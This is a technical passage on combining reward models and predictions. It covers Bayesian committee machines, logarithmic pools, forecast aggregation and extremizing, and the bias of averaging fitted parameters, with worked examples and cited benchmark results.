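This has the same form as the exact rule for merging posteriors, with the reference policy in place of the prior. If the designer averages the rewards using weights that sum to one, the reference policy cancels and the result is the logarithmic pool of the policies.

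Suppose the robot's reference policy goes round the rug 25% of the time, and τ is 1. Training on the comparison model alone raises this to 50%, and on the rating model alone to 67%. In odds, the reference is 1:3 and the two trained policies are 1:1 and 2:1. Multiplying these last two gives 2:1, or 67%. Dividing that once by the reference odds gives 6:1, or 86%, which is what training on the summed rewards would produce. Averaging the rewards instead of summing them would give √2:1, or 59%.

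Adding two reward models is risky when they are based on the same evidence. If the designer adds a copy of the comparison model to itself, every reward difference doubles, and the robot goes round the rug 75% of the time instead of 50%, even though the copy adds no evidence. Averaging avoids this problem, but neither method protects against a single very low score. If one of two models wrongly scores a good run 10 points too low, averaging multiplies that run's unscaled probability by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

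These equations describe the best policies for whole outputs, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the policies' probabilities for each next token and rescaling at every step does not in general give the same distribution over finished texts.

### Tresp's committee machine

*A Bayesian Committee Machine* (Tresp, 2000) uses Bayes' rule to combine the predictions of models trained on separate datasets. The models are usually Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the covariances, for example so that similar runs tend to have similar rewards. Computing time for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of data points, and *Distributed Gaussian Processes* puts the practical limit at around 10,000 points.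 Splitting the data makes larger problems manageable.

Let r* be the reward of a new run. With two datasets, Bayes' rule gives

p(r* | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(r*) · p(D₁ | r*) · p(D₂ | D₁, r*)

The committee machine makes one approximation, which is to replace the last factor with p(D₂ | r*). From there the derivation is the same as for the exact rule, with r* in place of the whole reward function. For M datasets it gives

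p(r* | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ p(r* | D₁) · … · p(r* | D_M) / p(r*)^(M−1)

For normal distributions, the precision of the merged prediction is the sum of the models' precisions minus (M − 1) times the prior precision:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_M² − (M − 1)/σ₀²

With a prior mean of zero, the merged mean is

μ = σ² · (μ₁/σ₁² + … + μ_M/σ_M²)

With a prior variance of 5, the formula combines the predictions of 4 and 1 from the start of this section into a mean of 4.05 and a variance of 0.95. The mean is correctly higher than either prediction, because both sources agree on a reading of 5 and the prior pulled each model's prediction towards zero. The noise variance is 1.25 for the comparison model's reading and 20 for the demonstration model's, so the prior pulled the demonstration model's prediction further.

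The exact rule requires the sources to be independent given the whole reward function. The committee machine makes the stronger assumption that they are independent given only the reward of the new run. Two sources with independent noise can easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because both may contain information about other runs that resemble the new one.

Predicting one run at a time can even reverse a ranking. Take two runs, A and B, whose rewards have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratings measure B's reward as 2, and the comparisons measure A's reward as 1 point higher than B's, both with a noise variance of 0.01. A joint fit puts A at 2.92 and B at 1.95. The committee machine, applied to each run separately, gives the same value for B but puts A at 0.50. As with the speed and tilt weights, it leaves out a covariance, in this case between the predictions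 for A and B.

If the designer has each model predict A and B together and merges the full two-by-two covariance matrices, the committee reproduces the joint answer exactly. Tresp found, "somewhat surprisingly", that performance improves when the committee predicts several points at once. Performance is optimal when there are at least as many points as the estimator has degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent quantities that determine the function. For a reward with two weights, two suitably different runs are enough. For a large neural network, the necessary covariance matrix would be as unmanageable as the one for its parameters.

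The formula with means and variances suits numerical data such as ratings. *The Generalized Bayesian Committee Machine*, also from 2000, extends Tresp's approach to classification and counts. This extension is closer to what a designer with yes-or-no comparisons would need.

### Repairs to the product

The table gives each rule's mean and standard deviation for a new run's reward in two extreme cases, which help show what each later repair does. Both cases have 100 models, and the new run's reward has prior mean 0 and variance 1. In the repeated case, every model has an exact measurement of the same old run, so 99 of the measurements are redundant. The old run's reward is 1 and has a correlation of 0.3 with the new run's. In the independent case, each model has its own noisy reading of the new run, as in the earlier example of counting the prior 100 times.

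| Rule | Repeated evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.30 ± 0.95 | 0.99 ± 0.10 |
| Plain product | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.30 ± 0.95 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| Bayesian committee machine | 3.03 ± 0.30 | 0.99 ± 0.10 |
| Robust committee machine | 1.06 ± 0.83 | 0.97 ± 0.17 |
| Generalised robust committee machine | 0.30 ± 0.95 | 0.96 ± 0.21 |

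The plain product is overconfident in both cases. It also gives each expert what Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process Predictions*, describe as "veto" power. Suppose three models give a 90% chance that the owner minds the rug and a fourth gives 0.01%. The normalized product is 7%. If the fourth model is slightly misspecified and far too confident, it alone makes the combined estimate badly wrong.

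Their generalised product gives each expert an exponent that depends on the point to be predicted:

w_i = ½ · (log σ₀² − log σ_i²)

This is the drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from the expert's prior to its posterior. An expert whose data are uninformative about the new run has σ_i = σ₀ and gets an exponent of zero. In their experiments, Cao and Fleet also rescaled the exponents to sum to one, which makes the rule a logarithmic pool with weights that change from point to point. They trained 512 experts on 256 points each. On a dataset from a simulated robot arm, the generalised product reduced the standardised squared error from 0.543 to 0.346, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. The error bars improved much more.

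The exponents filter out experts with no relevant data, but not experts that are confidently wrong. Cao and Fleet acknowledge that a large drop in entropy doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction. A pool with weights that sum to one averages its members' precisions, so it cannot become more certain than its most certain member, which is why it does so poorly with independent evidence in the table.

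The committee machine has the opposite problem. It is exact for independent evidence, but in the repeated case it predicts 3.03 from measurements that all equal 1. Dividing a weak prediction of 0.30 by the prior turns it into a very noisy reading of 3.33, and 100 such readings overwhelm the prior. *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, by Deisenroth and Ng, describes this as a problem of weak experts, which appear when each model has few data near the point in question. When 2 million flight records were split among 8,192 experts to predict delays, the committee machine had a typical error of 55.8 minutes, compared with 35.5 minutes for the plain product, which does not correct for the prior.

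Deisenroth and Ng's robust committee machine keeps the division by the prior and adds the entropy exponents, without making them sum to one:

p(r* | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ p(r* | D₁)^w₁ · … · p(r* | D_M)^w_M / p(r*)^(w₁ + … + w_M − 1)

The robust Bayesian committee machine had an error of 34.4 minutes on the flight data. Its exponents weaken uninformative experts, but they have no basis in Bayes' rule, and with only one model the formula does not return that model's own prediction. If the model has reduced the variance from 1 to 0.01, its exponent is 2.3, and the robust machine gives a variance of 0.004 instead of 0.01. In their 2015 paper, Cao and Fleet could not replicate the machine's published results, particularly for uncertainty.

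### Consistency and the gap to a full fit

*Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2018) proves that several of these rules stay wrong even with unlimited data. As the number of experts grows, and the amount of data per expert grows at least as fast, the correct variance for a new noisy observation approaches the noise variance. The plain product, the committee machine and the robust committee machine instead give a variance that approaches zero. When the data are split randomly, the means of both committee machines are also too large by a constant factor, which is 25% if the function has prior variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The equal-weight logarithmic pool converges correctly with a random split, but it is too cautious when each expert covers its own region.

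Their generalised robust machine gives all the experts some data in common. The designer draws a random subset D_c from the whole dataset, fits one expert to it, and refits every other expert to its own data plus D_c. The new rule divides by the prediction from D_c instead of the prior:

p(r* | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ p(r* | D_c, D₂)^w₂ · … · p(r* | D_c, D_M)^w_M / p(r* | D_c)^(w₂ + … + w_M − 1)

The first exponent, w₂, is 1 because that step involves no approximation. Each of the others measures how much that expert's own data reduce the uncertainty left by D_c. In the repeated case, the reduction is zero, so 98 experts have an exponent of zero and the answer is exact. Liu and colleagues proved that the mean and variance converge to the correct values however the designer splits the rest of the data. But the experts must share raw data, so they are no longer quite separate fits.

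Part of the trouble with the older rules comes from multiplying predictions of noisy observations instead of predictions of the underlying function, which Cohen, Mbuvha and colleagues (2020), in *Healing Products of Gaussian Processes*, found in several studies with poor results. Every expert's prediction of the owner's next rating includes the same unavoidable noise in that rating, and multiplying the predictions treats this noise as something that more experts can average away. Combining predictions of the reward itself, and adding the noise afterwards, removes this error. Other inconsistencies remain, since Liu and colleagues cite a proof that the older rules can also fail for certain arrangements of noise-free data.

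Cohen and colleagues compared several combination rules with a full Gaussian process on four datasets small enough to make the full process feasible. They gave each expert a cluster of similar points and combined the experts' predictions of the function. The table shows the root-mean-square errors.

| Dataset and size | Full Gaussian process | Generalised robust machine | Robust machine | Logarithmic pool, equal weights |
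|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, 1,030 | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.343 | 0.370 |
| Airfoil, 1,503 | 0.331 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.474 |
| Parkinsons, 5,875 | 0.320 | 0.345 | 0.339 | 0.713 |
| Power, 9,568 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.318 |

Both robust machines stayed within 9% of the full fit, while equal weights more than doubled the error on one dataset. Cohen and colleagues used weights that sum to one and are proportional to exp(−T · σ_i²), so a large T puts nearly all the weight on the most certain experts. Their method did about as well as the generalised robust machine with roughly an eighth of the computation for prediction. When the weights sum to one, the prior's exponent in the robust machine is zero, which makes the machine identical to the logarithmic pool.

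Relying on the most certain expert makes sense when each expert covers its own region of a single dataset. The strategy can fail when reward sources complement each other at the same point, as they often do. In the example with runs A and B, it would take A's reward from the comparisons alone and return the same misleading 0.50. These experiments measure the loss from splitting one kind of data for speed, so they probably understate what a designer could lose by splitting ratings from comparisons.

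Another repair is to model the dependence between experts directly. Liu and colleagues describe a method that uses the kernel to calculate how the experts' predictions covary. It is consistent, but for every new point it has to invert a matrix with one row per expert. *Gaussian Graphical Models as an Ensemble Method for Distributed Gaussian Processes* (Jalali and Kasneci, 2022) estimates the dependence from the predictions themselves. On a one-dimensional test function with 10,000 data points and 10 to 40 experts, both methods beat the rules that assume independence, and the newer method was much faster. However, the newer method produces only a best guess, without error bars.

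### One prior for every expert

Dividing by the prior M − 1 times makes sense only if every expert started from the same prior. For Gaussian processes, this means the same kernel and hyperparameters, the settings that determine how large the function's values tend to be and how quickly they change between points. If the demonstration model assumes that rewards vary by about 1 point and the comparison model assumes 10, the two models have no single prior to divide out.

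The standard solution is to train the experts jointly with shared hyperparameters, so they are less separate than the word "committee" suggests. In *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, each expert computes the log-likelihood of its own data under the current hyperparameters, and the system chooses the hyperparameters that maximise the sum. The experts therefore exchange information throughout training, but not their raw data. Deisenroth and Ng add that sharing hyperparameters prevents individual experts from overfitting. Each source can have its own noise level, since that describes the source rather than the reward.

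Hyperparameters that suit a small dataset can be wrong for the merged result, even if every expert uses the same ones. Szabó and van Zanten (2017), in *An asymptotic analysis of distributed nonparametric methods*, studied this with a signal made of infinitely many components, which m machines observe with independent noise. Each machine smooths its data to reduce the noise in its estimate (variance), but too much smoothing flattens real detail (bias). To balance these errors, a machine with a fraction of the data needs heavier smoothing than a machine with all of it. Averaging the m results cancels much of the noise but doesn't restore the lost detail, because every machine flattened the same details.

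With n units of data and a signal of smoothness s, the best possible error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(1+2s)). Szabó and van Zanten proved that when the data are split across m machines, simple averaging of the local posteriors does no better for some signals than (n/m)^(−s/(1+2s)), the rate for one machine's share of the data. With s = 1 and 40 machines, the two rates differ by a factor of 3.4. The chance that the error bars contain the true signal also tends to zero, even if they are widened by any fixed factor.

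Some of the remedies Szabó and van Zanten examined, which adjust each machine's prior or likelihood, restore the right balance, but only by using the signal's true smoothness, which in practice has to be estimated from the data. They show that a distributed version of a standard tuning method cannot recover certain signals at the best rate, although the ordinary version can. In a simulation with 40 machines, the distributed version smoothed too much and gave error bars that were too narrow. Local tuning may be hard because each machine's data are too noisy to show small details. For example, a detail of size 0.1 is hard to distinguish from noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each machine, but pooling the data from all 40 machines reduces the noise to about 0.05, which makes the detail easier to detect.

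Some experiments seem to favour separate tuning. In the 2015 paper by Cao and Fleet, letting each expert in the generalised product learn its own hyperparameters reduced the standardised squared error from 0.316 to 0.187 on the robot-arm data, and from 0.499 to 0.050 on another robotics dataset. But the shared hyperparameters in that comparison were learned from a single random subset of the data, which made them a weak baseline. The argument for separate tuning is stronger when the function behaves differently in different regions. *Adaptation using spatially distributed Gaussian Processes* (2023) reports that if the data are split by region, the local fits can estimate the smoother parts of a signal substantially better than a standard Gaussian process fitted to all the data. The pooled fit does worse there because it assumes the same smoothness everywhere, and more data would not correct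 that misspecification.

### A committee of dialogue policies

Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning*, applied Tresp's formula to learned values in a spoken dialogue system that helped people find restaurants, hotels or laptops. For each topic, a Gaussian process estimated the total future reward of each possible reply. Before every reply, the committee machine merged the estimates from all three topics, so that a topic with little data could draw on the others. To allow this merging, they matched attributes across topics by how informative the attributes were. For instance, a laptop's drive range corresponded to whether a restaurant was good for a particular meal.

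The experiment used 250 simulated training dialogues per topic and compared the committee with three alternatives: a policy trained only on the topic's 250 dialogues, a policy trained on all 750 dialogues across topics, and a policy trained on 750 dialogues on that one topic. The table gives the average reward per dialogue, with margins of about 0.2.

| Topic | Own 250 dialogues | One policy on all 750 | Committee | 750 dialogues on the topic |
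|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 5.73 | 6.32 | 7.37 | 7.34 |
| Laptops with 6 attributes | 7.92 | 9.34 | 9.89 | 9.25 |
| Laptops with 11 attributes | 6.46 | 7.18 | 8.52 | 8.68 |

The committee beat the single policy on every topic and roughly matched the policy with three times as much relevant data. The single policy had no parameter for how the topics differed, so the result shows that the committee beat naive pooling but not that it would beat joint training. The committee also chose the replies during training, so its members learned from different dialogues than the other policies did. In a test with human users, the committee again did better than a laptop policy trained on its own, but Gašić and colleagues did not include a pooled policy in that comparison.

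The rewards in this system came from a fixed formula that gave 20 points for a successful dialogue and deducted 1 point per turn. None of these works applies a committee machine to reward models learned from human feedback. The closest method is the average that Metz and colleagues tried in their control tasks, which gave less weight to uncertain models but did not divide out a prior. A full committee of reward models would need reliable variances and a common zero point. Adding 100 to all of one model's scores doesn't change that model's rankings. But if the weights vary from run to run, it raises the combined score more for the runs where that model is most certain, which can change which run ranks first.

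## Combining forecasts versus pooling the information behind them

Every formula for merging predictions assumes something about how much the evidence behind them overlaps. People who combine forecasts often have to guess the overlap, because a forecaster may report only a number. Research on combining forecasts includes some of the clearest cases of information lost in merging, and also cases where an average of small models forecasts better than one model with all the information.

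### The same reports from different evidence

Someone tosses two fair coins. Anna sees only the first and Ben only the second, and each gives the probability that the coins landed differently. Both say 50% whatever they see, so a formula that combines their reports always gets the same inputs and can't do better than answering 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If Anna and Ben shared what they saw, they would know the answer with certainty. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) uses this example to prove that, without assumptions about the forecasters' information, no rule for combining two forecasts can guarantee a better result than ignoring both.

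Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a 50% chance of rain and each report 80% after looking at some evidence. Each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds of rain by 4. If their evidence is independent given whether it rains, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If they read the same weather bulletin, the combined probability is still 80%, even though their reports are identical in both cases.

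Even when the evidence is known to be independent, merging posteriors exactly also requires the prior, because the rule has to divide it out. If the prior probability of rain was 90% and two forecasters each report 80%, both found evidence against rain, and the combined probability is 64%.

### Why a coherent forecaster cannot simply average

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, ask which formulas for combining opinions can follow from a joint probability distribution over the event and the experts' opinions. They treat someone as an expert if you would adopt that person's probability as your own after hearing nothing else. They show that, under this definition, the weights in a linear pool cannot all be strictly positive.

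Suppose two experts report probabilities p₁ and p₂, and your combined probability is always a weighted average of the two, with positive weights that sum to one. If you have heard only p₁, your probability is p₁, so you must expect the combined probability to equal p₁ on average once you hear the other report. You must therefore expect p₂ to equal p₁ on average. By the same reasoning, if you have heard only p₂, you must expect p₁ to equal p₂ on average. Together, these conditions make the expected value of (p₁ − p₂)² zero, so the experts must always agree.

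An average is therefore never the exact answer for two such experts with different information. It may still be a good approximation, or help protect against experts who don't deserve that much trust.

### Information overlap and extremizing

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, propose the partial information framework, in which forecasts differ because forecasters use different information. Each forecaster in the framework is calibrated, which means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They propose it as an alternative to the idea that every forecaster measures the same "true" probability with some random error. That idea is a common justification for averaging, but they find it implausible.

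Their main model treats the evidence as a large pool of small pieces, each counting for or against the event, which happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of a share δ of the pool. Any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their pieces in common. The model works with probits, which convert a probability to a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. With N forecasters, the best combination of their reports is

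combined probit = average probit × γ · √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

If Anna and Ben each see 30% of the pool and report 80%, the combined probability is 80% with complete overlap, 89% with half overlap and 99% with none. The 99% is higher than the 94% in the rain example because "independent" means something different here. In the rain example, the evidence was independent once the outcome was known, so the outcome tended to make the reports agree. In the pool model, pieces that don't overlap are independent even without knowing the outcome, so agreement is less common and is stronger evidence.

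γ is the number of forecasters with no overlap who would provide as much information as the actual group. If every pair in a group of 24 forecasters shares half its information, the group provides only as much information as 1.92 forecasters with no overlap. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) derives equivalences of this kind, in which m dependent experts provide as much information as k independent ones, with k at most m.

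Moving an average forecast further towards 0 or 1 is called extremizing. Forecasters had long done this because it worked, with little theory about how far to move the average. Satopää and colleagues compared the average of the forecasters' probits with the probit of someone who has all their information. The ratio of the second to the first varies from case to case, but its median is above 1 unless everyone has the same information. Extremizing slightly is therefore more likely to help than to harm. It can still harm, because the ratio can take any value, even a negative one.

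An average forecast needs more extremizing when it combines more forecasters or more diverse information, and less when the forecasters collaborate. Consistent with this, the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, found that the average of a team of its best forecasters often needed little or no extremizing. These "superforecasters" knew a lot and worked in groups, so each forecast already reflected most of what the others knew.

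Satopää and colleagues tested their formula on 44 superforecasters and 123 world events, 23 of which happened. They estimated δ and λ separately for each event from the forecasts alone, which is possible because well-informed forecasts tend to be further from 50% and forecasts based on shared information tend to be close together. The mean squared error was 0.132 for the plain average, 0.128 for the average probit and 0.123 for their formula. Forecasting the overall frequency of events every time would have given 0.152. Their formula's improvement over the plain average is worthwhile but modest, and it comes from one small set of events.

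### Rules for unknown overlap

Robust aggregation is more cautious. The analyst chooses a rule for combining forecasts and measures its regret, which is the largest expected squared distance from the fully informed forecast that the assumptions allow. Arieli and colleagues prove that when two forecasters share a prior and have evidence that is independent given the outcome, any rule that uses only their forecasts has a regret of at least (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225.

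The proof uses two worlds that can produce the same reports. Choose a number x between 0 and ½.

1. In the first world, the event has prior probability x. Each forecaster runs a separate test, which is always positive if the event will happen and positive with probability x/(1 − x) if it won't. After a positive test, a forecaster reports exactly 50%. After two positive tests, the correct probability is 1 − x.
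2. The second world is the mirror image. The prior is 1 − x, a negative test leads to a report of 50%, and after two negative tests the correct probability is x.
3. In both worlds, the chance that both forecasters report 50% is x/(1 − x).
4. The rule has to give the same answer to these reports in both worlds. Whatever that answer is, its squared distance from the correct one, averaged over the two worlds, is at least (½ − x)².
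5. In at least one of the worlds, the expected loss is therefore at least x/(1 − x) · (½ − x)². This is largest at x = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19, where it equals the bound in the theorem.

At that value of x, when both forecasts are 50%, the correct combined forecast can be either 81% or 19%, depending on the prior. A simple rule still comes close to the lower bound, with a regret of 0.0260. It uses the average of the two forecasts as an estimate of the prior, then applies the exact rule for independent evidence. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) computes a rule whose estimated regret almost matches the bound.

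More forecasters make the guarantee worse. Suppose 750 of 1,000 independent forecasters say 75% and the other 250 say 25%. Arieli and colleagues construct one world with a prior of 50% in which this pattern means the event almost certainly happens, and another with a prior of 70% in which it almost certainly doesn't. Someone who knew the prior could combine these forecasts perfectly. By extending the construction, they prove that without the prior, the lowest regret anyone can guarantee approaches 0.25 as the number of forecasters grows, which is no better than always saying 50%.

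The aggregator can also get the missing information by asking forecasters what they expect the others to say, which *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) analyses. In the example with a thousand forecasters, someone who says 75% should expect about 63% of the others to agree if the prior was 50%, but 91% if it was 70%. Most of this theory concerns yes-or-no events. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) reports that earlier schemes can perform poorly when the aggregator doesn't know which values the outcome can take.

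*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) studies forecasts of numerical quantities and allows many kinds of overlap. It excludes cases like the two coins by requiring the forecasters' information to be substitutable, which roughly means that each further piece is worth less when more is already known. The table gives the share of the possible reduction in squared error that each method guarantees, where 0 is no better than the prior and 1 is as good as having all the information.

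| Forecasters | One chosen at random | Plain average | Upper limit for any rule without the prior | Extremized average, prior known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Averaging thus gives close to the best guarantee possible from the forecasts alone, but that guarantee weakens as the number of forecasters grows. Suppose the quantity is the sum of five independent parts and each forecaster knows one part. Each forecaster then adds the known part to the prior averages of the other four, so the plain average moves only a fifth of the correct distance from the prior. Multiplying that movement by five gives the exact answer. If all five forecasters had the same information, the right multiplier would be one. Neyman and Roughgarden recommend a multiplier between these two, which approaches √3 (about 1.73)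 for large groups.

The cup robot's feedback in the two-weight example doesn't meet their condition. The demonstrations alone don't reduce the tilt weight's variance, but they reduce it by 0.48 once the ratings are known, so their value rises when more is known. The guarantees for averaging therefore don't apply to this kind of complementary feedback.

### When an average beats the larger model

Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, show that a plain average of forecasts can beat one large model even when the large model has all the information and the correct form. The large model can lose because it has to estimate more coefficients from the same data, which increases its estimation error.

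A simple version of their set-up has an outcome that depends on two uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1:

y = θ · x₁ + θ · x₂ + noise

The large model estimates both coefficients by least squares from T observations. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each estimate has a variance of about σ²/T, which adds 2σ²/T to the forecast's expected squared error. The alternative is to fit one regression to x₁ and another to x₂ and average their forecasts. This halves both estimated coefficients, so their variance contributes only σ²/(2T). But it also discards half of each predictor's true effect, which adds θ²/2. The average therefore has the smaller error when

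σ²/T > θ²/3

With θ = 0.5 and 100 observations, σ has to exceed 2.9. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.8, a σ of about 0.9 is enough, because each small regression then captures most of the other predictor's effect.

Huang and Lee checked this by simulation with θ = 0.5. They fitted the models to a moving window of 100 or 1,000 observations, forecast the next value 100 times, and repeated this 1,000 times for the short window and 100 times for the long one. The table gives the mean squared error of the plain average divided by that of the large model, so a value below 1 means the average had the lower error.

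| Noise (σ) | Uncorrelated, 100 observations | Uncorrelated, 1,000 observations | Correlation 0.8, 100 observations | Correlation 0.8, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.955 | 2.946 | 1.133 | 1.131 |
| 1 | 1.109 | 1.123 | 0.997 | 1.008 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 1.004 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.999 |

The average's advantage is never more than 1.5% in this table, but in the worst case its error is almost three times as large. The advantage looks small partly because, when σ is large, most of the error in both methods comes from noise in the outcome itself, which no method can predict.

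The large model in this comparison also had no prior on its coefficients. Averaging helps here because it shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and a designer can do the same inside the large model. With σ = 4 and 100 uncorrelated observations, estimation adds about 0.32 to the large model's squared error and 0.205 to the average's. A normal prior on the large model's coefficients, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, reduces its figure to about 0.195. That prior happens to suit the true coefficients, and a badly chosen one could do worse, but the comparison mainly shows the risk of fitting a large model to noisy data without shrinkage.

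Huang and Lee also argue that if the large model omits a relevant third variable, the average can beat it even with unlimited data. This can't be right in their linear set-up. With unlimited data, the large regression becomes the best linear forecast from x₁ and x₂. An average of the two small regressions is also a linear forecast from x₁ and x₂, so it can at best match the large regression.

Their simulations do show an advantage that persists at 1,000 observations when x₁ and x₂ are negatively correlated with the missing variable, but it is at most 0.2%. In that example, the missing variable almost cancels the effects of the other two, leaving net coefficients of about 0.04. Effects that small take a lot of data to estimate. By the same kind of calculation as above, the large model moves ahead after roughly 1,500 observations at the lowest noise level.

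### The forecast combination puzzle

Forecasters could weight each model by its past performance, but equal weights often work better in practice than estimated optimal weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Huang and Lee argue that this happens because the estimated weights contain errors and equal weights are often close to optimal anyway, especially when all the predictors are weak.

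Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1.0 and 1.2 and a covariance of 0.8. The best weights are two thirds on the first and one third on the second, which give an error variance of 0.933. Equal weights give 0.950, so the best weights reduce the variance by less than 2%. If the weights are estimated from fewer than about 56 past forecasts, errors in the estimates add more variance than that on average.

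Huang and Lee also tried to predict the equity premium, the return on US shares above the risk-free rate, from 12 financial variables with data from 1927 to 2003. For monthly forecasts from 1969 onwards, they compared each method's squared error with a benchmark that predicted the historical average. The equal-weight average of 12 small regressions had 1.8% less error than the benchmark, while one regression on all 12 variables had 1.0% more. Three versions of the average with estimated weights had 6% to 10% more error, but pulling one set of estimated weights strongly towards equality reduced its error to 2.4% below the benchmark. For forecasts starting in 1980, the equal-weight average had only 0.6% less error than the benchmark, and the regression on all 12 variables had 5.9% more.

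### Pooling across cities and prices

Economists face a related choice when they forecast the same kind of outcome for many units, such as house prices in different cities. They can fit a separate model to each city or one model to all of them. Each separate model is fitted to little data, but a pooled model ignores real differences between cities. *Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2025) compares both approaches with intermediate methods. One of these is empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling, which fits separate coefficients for each unit and pulls them towards a common average estimated from all the data.

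Suppose the true coefficients vary between cities with a variance of 0.01, and each city's own estimate has an error variance of 0.04. Using the overall average for every city gives an expected squared error of 0.01, if there are enough cities to estimate that average precisely. Giving the city's own estimate a weight of 0.2 and the overall average a weight of 0.8 reduces the error to 0.008. If the cities differed more, the best weight on each city's own estimate would be higher. Empirical Bayes estimates that weight from the data.

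Pesaran and colleagues tested the methods on house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and on 187 categories of consumer prices. For house prices, pooling reduced the average squared error by 8% compared with separate models, but the separate models did better when the predictors were close to their sample averages. Separate models gave the worst forecasts in more than half of the areas, and both empirical Bayes and combinations of forecasts beat them in over 90%.

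Full pooling was riskier for consumer prices, where it gave the best forecasts for 20% of the categories but the worst for 40%. Separate models were worst for 44%. Empirical Bayes, which pools partially, beat the separate models for 98% of the categories and was never the worst method. Pooling fully or not at all can therefore produce poor forecasts for some units, while partial pooling loses little accuracy when the units are alike.

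### Which lessons apply to reward models

For rewards, Huang and Lee's argument about estimation error often favours pooling. Their small models use different predictors, so the large model has more coefficients than either. Separate reward models usually score the same features but are fitted to different judgements. If the cup robot's reward has two weights, fitting demonstrations, comparisons and ratings separately means estimating six weights from sixty-three judgements, and each estimate is noisier because it uses only some of them. A joint fit estimates only two weights, plus any parameters that describe the sources, such as the owner's mood. The case for a simple average is stronger when the joint model needs many extra parameters and the designer has no good prior for them.

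The panel results are most relevant when the sources are groups of people with similar but not identical preferences. A separate reward for each group corresponds to a separate model for each city, and naive pooling corresponds to the single pooled model. Forecasters can eventually check their forecasts against actual house prices, whereas nobody observes a group's true reward. A designer can test a reward model on further judgements from the same group, but those judgements may share the errors in its training data.

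Extremizing suits a reward model's probabilities for fixed facts, but not its predictions of choices. Whether the owner minds the rug is a fixed fact, so independent evidence should move its probability towards 0 or 1, as it did when 70% and 64% combined to give 81%. But suppose two models, fitted to separate comparisons, both predict that the owner will pick run A over run B 80% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that 80% reflects the owner's inconsistency as well as the reward, so more evidence should make the designer more certain of the 80% itself. Extremizing it to 94% would wrongly treat the owner as twice as consistent, or the reward difference as twice as large.

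Reward designers who collected the feedback themselves can check which people and runs appear in more than one dataset, and build that overlap into the model. Someone who downloads finished reward models without their training data cannot check this, much like someone who receives two forecasts of 80% without the evidence behind them.

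## Averaging fitted parameters: what splitting the data costs

When several reward models use the same features, a designer can also merge them by averaging their fitted weights. Most of what statisticians know about this comes from an easier case, where they divide one large dataset at random among many machines to save time, fit the same model on each machine and average the results. This is called one-shot averaging because each machine sends its results only once. Every machine gets the same kind of data, so any loss of accuracy comes from the splitting alone.

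### A random split with plenty of data

Rosenblatt and Nadler (2015), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, divide N observations at random among m machines, so each has n = N/m. They prove that if n grows while the number of machines and the number of parameters stay fixed, the ratio of the average's error to the pooled fit's error tends to 1. The theorem requires a single best parameter value, a loss that curves upwards around it in every direction, and some smoothness. It allows a penalty on large weights only if the analyst fixes the penalty in advance.

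The proof rests on the fact that, with plenty of data, an estimate is itself nearly an average. Each observation pushes the estimate some distance from the true value, and

estimate from one part ≈ true value + average push of its n observations

Averaging the fits from m equal parts therefore gives the same leading error as the pooled fit, namely the average shift that the N observations cause in the estimate. Splitting the data makes the estimate worse through the smaller remainder that this approximation leaves out.

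### Why averaging leaves the bias

Suppose the run round the rug is better by 1 and β = 1, so the owner picks it 73% of the time. In a part of the data with 50 comparisons, the estimated difference is the log-odds of the owner's choices. If the owner picks the run 37 times, the estimate is 1.05. Six more picks would raise it by 0.77, but six fewer would lower it by only 0.56. Chance variation therefore makes the estimate about 0.025 too high on average.

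Every part has this bias in the same direction, so averaging can't remove it. The random errors do cancel:

| Data | Standard deviation of either estimate | Bias of the pooled fit | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons in 20 parts | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 comparisons in 2,000 parts | 0.007 | 0.00001 | 0.025 |

With 20 parts the bias hardly matters, but with 2,000 it is more than three times the standard deviation. Rosenblatt and Nadler prove more generally that, to second order, averaging the fits from m parts gives m times the bias of the pooled fit. For ordinary least squares with a correct linear model, both biases are zero.

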